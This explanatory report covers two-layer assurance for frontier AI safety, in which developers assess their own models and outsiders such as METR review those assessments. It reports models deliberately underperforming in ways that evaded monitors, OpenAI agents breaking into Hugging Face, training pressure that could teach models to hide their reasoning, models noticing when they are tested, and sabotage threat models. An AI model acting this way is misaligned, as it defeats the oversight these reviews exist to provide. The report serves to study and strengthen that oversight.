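# Developer self-assessment and regulator review as assurance for AI safety evaluations

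## What is two-layer assurance for AI safety evaluations?

In two-layer assurance, the developer of an AI system assesses whether the system is safe enough, and an outside body reviews that assessment. The developer may use its own staff or a paid consultant for the assessment. The reviewer may be a regulator, a government institute or a private evaluator. Of these, only a regulator has legal power to demand information, impose penalties or stop a release. Non-profit evaluators, which have no such power, have so far done most outside reviews of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time).

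The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and defines it as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman with staff of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), 2024) uses the word for the result of that process, "justified confidence" that a system works as claimed. Both senses are current, and in both the confidence should be justified. Assurance should give a customer better grounds for trusting a model than its maker's fame, and those grounds should hold up under some questioning.

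### The vocabulary

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people in the field use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" almost interchangeably, and the words risk losing their meaning. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a company has trained a model that writes software well, and some of its staff worry that the model could help a criminal break into a bank's network. They test the model on a hundred practice break-ins, and it completes twelve. A test like this, of what a model can do or tends to do, is called an evaluation. To judge the risk from the result, somebody still has to argue that the practice networks resemble real ones, that the model performed as well as it could, and that the company's filters would stop most criminals from getting this help. When the company concludes from the result and these arguments that the risk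 is acceptable, it has made a self-assessment. This is true even if a consultant writes the assessment, because the company chooses and pays the consultant.

A self-assessment can take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters because an argument for selling a model with its filters on is weak support for letting employees use it with the filters off. Some developers also write risk reports, which set out the risks of their models and why the developer finds them acceptable.

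Review begins when an outsider examines whether the evidence in the assessment supports its conclusion. A reviewer who has only the document may well notice a gap in the argument, but she cannot tell that a count reported as twelve was actually thirty. To find such an error she needs re-testing, which means running tests herself. Accepting the company's numbers without checking them is called reliance, and nearly every review involves some.

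"Audit" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Goodman reserves it for independent evaluations but acknowledges that companies also talk of auditing themselves. In her usage, an audit may check a developer's claims or measure the system against an outside standard, whatever the developer claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) requires auditors to do more. They must verify the developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The paper also uses "evaluation" broadly, to cover the company as well as the model. Under its definition of an audit, someone who critiques a risk report on a company's website has reviewed the report but has not conducted an audit.

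### Four jobs that people confuse

Any decision to release an AI system involves four jobs: producing the evidence, judging it, deciding on the release, and bearing the consequences if the judgement was wrong. Readers who hear that "outside experts tested the model" learn that outsiders helped with the evidence, but not whether those experts agreed with the developer's conclusion, or whether anyone would have stopped the release if they had disagreed.

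| Job | Self-declaration | Two-layer assurance | Testing by the state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the evidence | Developer | Developer, sometimes with re-testing by the reviewer | State body |
| Judging it | Developer | Developer, then the reviewer | State body |
| Deciding on release | Developer | Developer, unless the reviewer is a regulator that can stop it | State body |
| Bearing the consequences | Developer; people harmed | Developer; people harmed; the reviewer's share is often unclear | People harmed; developer; the state, politically |

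The people harmed appear only in the last row of the table, in every cell. This is the basic reason to involve someone other than the developer.

The four jobs resemble what Goodman calls an accountability chain, in which information (documentation, disclosure, access) supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences such as liability, regulation and lost customers. Her chain has no separate link for the release decision, and much of the confusion about outside review concerns that decision. According to Bogen, METR, a non-profit that designs and runs tests of frontier models, cautioned in 2024 that nobody should treat its evaluation work with AI companies as meaningful oversight.

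Testing by the state alone is an extreme case, useful mainly for contrast with two-layer assurance. Government institutes already test frontier models, and according to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. But the institutes tested alongside the developers, who still decided whether to release the models. A state that did much more would need a large staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), a study of nine high-risk regulatory regimes, recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that look inside the model. It estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for auditing, as it does for nuclear safety. One reason to leave the first assessment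 to the developer is that the state then needs fewer staff.

### Why split the work

The developer knows the system because it has the training data, the test logs, the unreleased versions and the engineers who remember past problems, but it also has a commercial interest in the product. A regulator doesn't have that interest, but it starts with little of the developer's knowledge. Brundage and colleagues describe the same trade-off between companies and outside assessors in general. A company's statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors are credible but often have too little access to judge the risk.

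A company's stake in the result can distort its self-assessment even if nobody lies. Bogen, who led responsible-AI work at Meta before she joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, says that a company free to assess itself as it likes may choose the test methods most likely to give good results, or emphasize good results and understate bad ones. She adds that staff may need a manager's approval to pursue a line of inquiry or share what they found, and that lawyers may discourage people from writing findings down for fear that a court will later ask for them. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the accountability report, says more generally that a company evaluating itself may be more forgiving than an outsider would be.

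Brundage and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully anticipate the risks their systems create in the outside world, and that close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. A reviewer may therefore contribute expertise as well as independence.

Outsiders without inside access can usually test only the public version of a product, and only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened. Bogen gives the example of a system that passes statistical tests for bias but relies on stereotypes that its outputs do not reveal. A reviewer who wants inside access normally has to sign a contract with the company under review, which reduces the reviewer's independence.

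How independent an outside audit is depends partly on the contract. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue, which sold assessments of video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA and then required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. A group of academics audited a second company, pymetrics. They published the contract and budget, their university took the money as a research grant before they delivered results, and the company could edit the findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to an apparent conflict of interest. Both audits count as "external", so readers also need to know the terms to judge how independent each one was.

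Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to describe such differences, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells auditors to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so for now outside reviews of frontier models are likely to rely a fair amount on what the company says.

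Developers could publish everything instead of submitting to a reviewer, but BSA, a software trade association, told NTIA that mandatory publication would lead companies to examine themselves less thoroughly. As a trade association, BSA has an interest in opposing such a requirement, but the worry is reasonable, and it applies less to a confidential review. Brundage and colleagues add that some details should stay secret and that others mean little to a reader without training. Both points favour a reviewer who sees more than the public does, though the public then has to trust that reviewer.

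### Where the model comes from

The pattern is much older than frontier AI. European countries have used it in environmental impact assessment since a 1985 directive. A company that wants to build a motorway or a power station hires consultants to write a statement of the likely effects. This statement supplies most of the evidence, but a public authority reviews it, hears objections and decides whether the project may go ahead.

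Britain adopted a similar system for offshore oil after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Until then, British offshore safety had depended largely on detailed rules and on inspectors who checked for compliance. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, recommended that each operator instead write a safety case for its own installation and submit it to the regulator. Regulations made in 1992 required this and prohibited operators from running a platform until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. The operator, not the regulator, remained responsible for running the platform safely after the case was accepted.

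In both regimes, a public authority can refuse approval. Most outside reviews of frontier AI use similar paperwork, but the reviewers lack that power.

NTIA's accountability report of March 2024 gave the idea its fullest early treatment in American AI policy. The agency had asked for public comment in April 2023 and received more than 1,440 responses, about 175 of them from organisations, nearly half of those from industry. One chapter, *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), comes close to describing two-layer assurance. It says internal assessments could be a "principal object of analysis and verification" for independent evaluators if companies make them available. NTIA wanted both internal and independent evaluations, with independent ones compulsory for some high-risk systems, but it doubted that there were yet enough competent auditors to require audits of all high-risk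 systems.

The commenters disagreed about whether companies needed to be compelled. The US Chamber of Commerce and several other business groups thought voluntary commitments would be enough. In a paper that NTIA cites, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC took nearly the opposite view, arguing that frameworks that rely mainly on audits, especially audits that companies run or pay for, tend to strengthen the largest firms and weaken regulators. Goodman partly accepted this objection, writing that independent evaluations do not reduce the need for regulators to inspect AI systems themselves.

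The report was not binding, but some of its ideas have since appeared in state law, including official standards for auditors. In September 2026, California passed laws that will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 but do not require developers to get audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### Regulators and third-party evaluators

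A third-party evaluator is a private or non-profit body, separate from the developer, that tests models or reviews assessments. It may know more about frontier models than any regulator. But what it can see and publish depends on an agreement with the developer, and it cannot fine anyone.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" over its systems, including one in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike California, which did not need OpenAI's consent to sue, the evaluators work on terms OpenAI agreed to. For instance, if an employee whom OpenAI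 has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Regulators have powers that private reviewers lack, but a private reviewer can provide the second layer of assurance if a public body backs it with some of those powers. When Meta settled a US Justice Department case over discriminatory housing advertisements in 2022, it agreed to write quarterly compliance reports and to engage an outside reviewer to verify them against negotiated metrics. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government could object and ask the court to choose another. The settlement also listed what Meta had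 to hand over and required disputes to go to the court, as Bogen describes.

Without such backing, an evaluator that finds a problem can only report it, if its contract allows. Bogen said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Regulators have weaknesses too, and a paper she co-wrote the same month warns of capture, in which an industry comes to steer the people who oversee it.

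So the value of a second signature on a safety assessment depends on who signs, what they saw and what they could have done about it. That leaves three questions. How do the two layers work, and how much does the outside check add? Could outside review replace the developer's own assessment? Who is responsible when both layers accept an assessment that turns out to be wrong?

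## How does the developer assess, and how does the reviewer check?

The company from the earlier example, whose model completed twelve of a hundred practice break-ins, now wants to sell the model to the public. Its case rests on the claim that the model stays below the company's own threshold for dangerous cyber capability. The company and its numbers are fictional. Real assessments are longer and messier but follow roughly the same steps.

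### How the developer builds its case

The company starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm with the system and how. Its staff choose a criminal with ordinary computer skills who wants to steal from a mid-sized bank. This choice determines what they need to measure. If they had chosen a foreign intelligence service, which already employs skilled hackers, they would have needed to measure how much time the model saves an expert, and a test of the model working alone would be of little use.

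Then they set the threshold, which the model crosses if it could take this criminal through a whole attack that he could not manage with tools already on the internet. Nobody can measure that directly, so the company counts how many of its hundred practice networks the model breaks into. Twenty of them have well-known holes that free software can exploit, so the company decides that a model that breaks into fewer than twenty adds little to what the criminal already has.

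Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call such a proxy a key risk indicator. They want developers to write an if-then rule that pairs it with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. In the example, twenty break-ins would require the company's filters to block 99 of every 100 requests for help with an attack. If the company could not meet that standard, it would have to pause development or release until it could. The company should derive both numbers from its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept.

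The next step is to test the model. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers didn't get it to perform at its best. Drawing out a model's full capability is called elicitation. Testers use a version that doesn't refuse, give it proper hacking tools, let it retry after a failure, and improve the software that surrounds it, which OpenAI calls the harness. OpenAI warns that the harness can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes.

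The model may also perform below its ability. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to do badly on tests, could do so in ways that evaded monitors built to catch this. The fictional company did a moderate amount of elicitation. It switched off refusals and supplied standard tools, but gave the model only one two-hour attempt at each network.

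The company also tests its safeguards by sending the filters 500 requests for help with an attack. The filters block 480 of them, or 96%. The 20 that get through cause little concern because the company claims that the model is below the threshold.

In the written argument, the developer claims that the criminal is the right person to worry about, that the practice networks resemble real ones, that the model's results reflect its full ability, and that twelve is fewer than twenty. Stelling and colleagues would class this as an inability argument, because it depends on the model lacking the dangerous skill. A developer can also make a control argument (the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the skill) or an alignment argument (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). Each of the three types needs different evidence.

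Before anyone signs the draft, colleagues from another team look for flaws in it. One engineer objects that a criminal wouldn't give up after a single attempt. The writers reply that two hours is generous, and they record the exchange in an appendix. The head of safety reads the main text and approves the release.

OpenAI described its version of this process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model passes through research, use by employees, and external release, and it needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. A Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee this work. But OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so outsiders can't be sure which decisions must go to it.

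### What internal audit adds

The engineer who objected and the authors who overruled him probably answer to the same executives. Companies usually address this problem with internal audit, which is still part of the self-assessment but reports directly to the board. Internal auditors examine whether a company's governance, risk management and controls work. They are meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information, which is more than most outsiders can expect. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace the discipline back to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector.

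An internal auditor at the fictional company would ask whether the company chose the number twenty before or after it saw the score, whether it tested the version it will sell, and whether anyone had a duty to resolve the engineer's objection. She would probably not repeat the break-ins.

Gomez and colleagues sort audits into three levels. A model-level audit checks whether the dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can do. A system-level audit covers the safeguards and processes around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. A governance-level audit covers who can stop a release and how concerns reach them. They judge that model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest, while governance audits are cheap and stay valid for longer. They also saw little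 evidence in 2025 that assurance at frontier developers covered governance. Outside evaluators were already testing models, so an internal auditor would probably add most by starting with governance.

An in-house audit team keeps secrets better than an outside firm but is less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, where a chief audit executive employed by the developer brings in specialists. Timing is also difficult. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen about once for every three releases.

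Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance that their risk management is adequate. This role is similar to internal audit, but the Code doesn't require internal audit by name, and companies can choose who fills the role.

### What companies commit to on paper

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

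The study uses "assurance processes" narrowly, to mean work that produces positive evidence of safety once security and filters are no longer enough, such as a safety case. It counts this work under risk treatment, where the median company scored 21%. Companies did worse on independent challenge. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Only Anthropic described a similar post in any detail.

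The most troublesome result for an outside reviewer is that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. A company that doesn't state how much risk it accepts still decides this implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders have trouble disputing that decision. The fictional company at least wrote down the number twenty and its reason for it, which a reviewer can challenge much more easily than a promise to avoid "significant" cyber risk.

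These scores measure written commitments, so they may be too low for companies that do more than they promise and too high for those that do less. The researchers scored the frameworks against a standard that several of them had helped write, and they accept that a young industry will score poorly compared with nuclear power. Some of the material is also dated, since OpenAI added its safety cases later. Still, a reviewer usually has to begin with the developer's documents, and in 2025 most of those documents contained little that the reviewer could hold the developer to.

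### How the reviewer takes the case apart

The fictional company sends its assessment to a non-profit evaluator. A regulator would follow much the same steps, but could demand the documents instead of asking for them.

The reviewer first identifies the claim and the decision it supports. She needs a claim specific enough to test, such as "The model breaks into fewer than twenty of these networks, which is a reason to sell it with the filters on," because "The model is safe" is too vague to check. OpenAI similarly advises anyone writing up an evaluation to state the claim that the test was designed to examine.

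Then she reads the assessment for completeness and logic. She lists everything that must be true for the conclusion to follow and looks for evidence for each item. This reveals two gaps without any testing. First, the company answered the engineer's objection with an opinion and never made a second attempt. Second, it chose the number twenty because twenty of the networks are easy, but a score of twelve is reassuring only if those twelve were among the easy ones, and the assessment doesn't show that they were.

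To find out, she asks for the test logs and reads those of all twelve successes and a few of the failures. Three of the successes were on hard networks. She then picks twenty of the 88 failures at random and runs them again with ten attempts each. The model gets into five. If the remaining failures behave the same way, the full count would be about 34 (the original twelve plus a quarter of 88). This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it casts doubt on the claim of "fewer than twenty".

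The evidence can be too large for a reviewer to read in full. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine when they investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and this cost roughly $400,000. A reviewer can also run her own tests instead of using the developer's. OpenAI says independent teams test early versions of its models this way, using their own methods. New tests aren't affected by mistakes in the developer's test set.

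The reviewer then interviews staff. In the example, she learns from the engineer that he once let the model retry over a weekend and was surprised by how far it got, which nobody had written down. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, and it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this non-public material. Interviews have limits too, because people may choose their words carefully in front of an outsider or move a sensitive discussion to a channel she can't see.

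The reviewer now has a list of faults, each of which the company could probably explain away, so she writes the strongest case she can that the claim is false. In it, a criminal rents the model for a month, lets it try each of a bank's systems fifty times, and runs it with free software that is better than the company's harness. With that setup, the model could well give him an attack he couldn't have managed alone. This exercise matters because a reviewer who only checks the developer's argument line by line can end up accepting the developer's framing of the problem.

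She then grades what she found:

- **Critical:** the company allowed one attempt per network. A few more attempts probably take the score past twenty.
- **Serious:** three of the twelve successes were on hard networks, which undermines the reason for choosing twenty in the first place.
- **Limit on use:** the assessment has no argument about employees using the model with its filters off, so the company shouldn't cite it to justify that.
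- **Minor:** two of the logs have the wrong date.

Given a chance to reply to the findings, the company reruns all hundred networks with ten attempts each, and the model succeeds on 31. The company then drops its original claim and argues instead that the model does cross the threshold but the filters keep the risk acceptable. This replaces an inability argument with a control argument, which depends entirely on the filters' 96% block rate. That rate hardly mattered to the original claim, and it falls short of the 99% in the company's own rule.

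METR's work with Anthropic is an example of such an exchange. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version, then reviewed a changed version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on how it had worked and how the two differed. METR (2026) took a similar approach to the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. In both cases it promised an updated review if changes in the public text materially affected its opinion. Without a promise like this, a company could get approval for one document and publish another. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, posting the reviews on 20 October and 5 November.

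Last, the reviewer may agree with the claim, reject it, or agree on conditions. In the fictional company's case, she rejects the original claim and won't agree to the new one until the filters improve. Her decision is an opinion from a non-profit, so the company could go ahead with the release anyway.

### Statements the reviewer has to take on trust

Some facts stay out of the reviewer's sight however many logs she reads. She can't see whether the company has a stronger version in another building, or whether it ran a test and left out the result. An assurance checklist deals with these by turning each one into a written statement that the developer must either confirm or decline to confirm. For the cyber example it might include the following:

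- The model you tested is at least as capable as the one we will sell.
- Nobody trained the model on these practice networks or on descriptions of them.
- We did nothing in training that would make the model do worse on cyber tests than it could.
- You have the results of every cyber test we ran on this model.
- We have passed on every concern that employees raised about these results.

When a company confirms a checklist, the reviewer is still relying on the company's word, because she has verified none of it. But someone at the company has to find out the answers, and a false statement is easier to hold against the company later than silence. A refusal to confirm an item is also informative. When the reviewer publishes the list, readers can see which parts of her conclusion depend on what the company told her.

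The main weakness is that an honest company can confirm something false. A checklist therefore works better against companies that conceal a problem than against those that don't know they have one. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic reported that a technical error had led it to base rewards partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such rewards could teach a model to hide its reasoning from monitors. Before it found the error, Anthropic could have denied in good faith that it trained models this way.

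Developers already make statements of this kind. For METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire from METR about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring.

OpenAI has agreed on a more formal procedure with Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The attestation requirement protects the developer at least as much as the reader. Under these terms, the reviewer in the cyber example could not have published the engineer's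 story about the weekend without the developer's attestation or independent evidence.

### How much of the model the reviewer can reach

A reviewer who can check fewer facts needs a longer checklist. Under the EU Code of Practice, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels, which they believe match the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The third column below applies these levels to the cyber example.

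| Level | What the reviewer gets | What she could check | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning; minimal information | Whether the model gets into a network when she asks it to | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words; substantial information | Whether a failure was a near miss, and where the company's own tests had gaps | A significant jump in capability |
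| AL3 ("white-box") | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further; comprehensive information | Whether further training brings out skills that ordinary testing missed | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

These levels describe access only, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade whole audits. A reviewer with AL3 access could still provide little assurance if, for instance, she had only three days to use it.

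Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to the access paper. The reviewer in the example ran ten attempts of up to two hours on each of twenty networks, for a total of up to 400 hours. She could finish in a week only if the company let her run several copies of the model at once.

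Giving evaluators more access also increases the risk to the developer. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out the model's size and design, and one given a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it or let it leak. The authors think companies can manage most of this risk with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. They acknowledge that setting up these protections takes staff time, which may be short near a release.

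### Working inside the company

A reviewer with complete access to a model still can't tell from the model alone whether employees use it safely. She would also need to see who can switch off the filters, what the monitoring covers, and what happens when an alarm goes off at night. This is the argument for embedded assessments, which give outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices.

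Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports its case for embedded evaluators with the Hugging Face attack, which arose during OpenAI's internal testing. Nobody could have caught it by examining a finished model shortly before release. Apollo wants to do this kind of work, so it isn't neutral, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. There is also evidence that training changes how models behave under test. Research cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* found that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. Concerning behaviour can also appear during training and no longer be visible in the final version, so a reviewer who sees only that version may miss it.

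An embedded reviewer at the fictional company could shorten her checklist considerably by searching the training data for the practice networks, comparing the tested version with the one awaiting release, and reading the messages in which the engineer first raised his objection.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues list seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make before such an assessment begins. They focus on the risks of AI that developers use internally, which explains the first row.

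| Choice | Options | What the authors recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least these three |
| How to gather information | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access that comparable employees have |
| How long to stay | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
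| When to assess | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| On what terms | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What to publish | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
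| Where to take serious problems | No set route; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, then government if those fail |

Evaluators who stay for years learn the systems well but may also grow friendly with the people they assess. One proposed remedy is for colleagues who work elsewhere to check the findings from time to time. Short reviews at the developer's invitation are easier to arrange, but a developer may invite reviewers when it expects favorable findings.

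Publication causes the most difficulty. Developers worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might fear having to hand over an evaluator's notes. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. An exit clause that lets developers block publication might persuade more of them to take part. But readers would then see only the reviews that developers accepted, and Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a guarantee against this.

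### From pledges to contracts

The earliest embedded assessments were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days on site and took six, and the evaluators couldn't query the model involved.

METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to probe OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The terms were fairly strict, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers were accompanied on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

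In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Reuters reported in October that, in the negotiations that followed, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

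Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

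METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The public would have no easy way to know if a critical review from this tier went unpublished.

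OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company's four evaluators have different jobs. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

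Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, so its task is the closest of the four to reviewing a self-assessment. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish what it finds. However, ITPro reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, so much of its work may help with the developer's own assessment.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but argued that it falls short of what Altman promised. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord,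 a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge.

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. Judging by the published terms, METR's position at Anthropic seems closer to an employee's than Apollo's at OpenAI does. METR works alongside staff whom Anthropic has encouraged to talk, while Apollo has a four-month term and a list of pre-approved contacts. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what it couldn't assess and how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

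## What have outside reviews of AI developers' assessments found?

Few outsiders have published a detailed review of how a frontier developer judged its own risks, and METR took part in most of those reviews. None of the reviewers was a regulator, and they worked from what the companies had published or agreed to show them.

### Errors that came out under questioning

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, which it defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or hiding a weakness in code for a later model to use. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, couldn't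 reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) ran from 20 August to 28 October. Both models covered by the risk report were already in use, so no release depended on the outcome. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour.

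METR graded each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue added real doubt to one of the claims without changing that conclusion, and a critical issue would probably have changed it. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version had 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic fixed many of the issues between the two versions, but the totals don't show exactly how many, because some issues in the final version were new.

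The most important correction concerned the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic monitors this text for signs of bad intent, which a model may learn to hide if training rewards or penalises what it writes there. In its answers to METR's assurance checklist, Anthropic first said its training had put only negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR couldn't have found this mistake by reading the report more carefully, because Anthropic itself had the facts wrong.

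Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had substantially revised its account of the threats and that the exercise had supported changes to training, some meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. An internal team had also reviewed the report, so METR's review was not solely responsible for these changes. Anthropic added that it didn't endorse every concern the two reviews raised and thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

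Three significant issues remained unresolved. METR thought Opus 4 might act on bad goals with almost no deliberation, and so without writing down anything suspicious. It also thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. Finally, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or its training data. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

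Two of METR's checks made little progress. In one, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, to test whether those answers were accurate. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. This is some evidence, but one interview at a company of that size can't rule out much.

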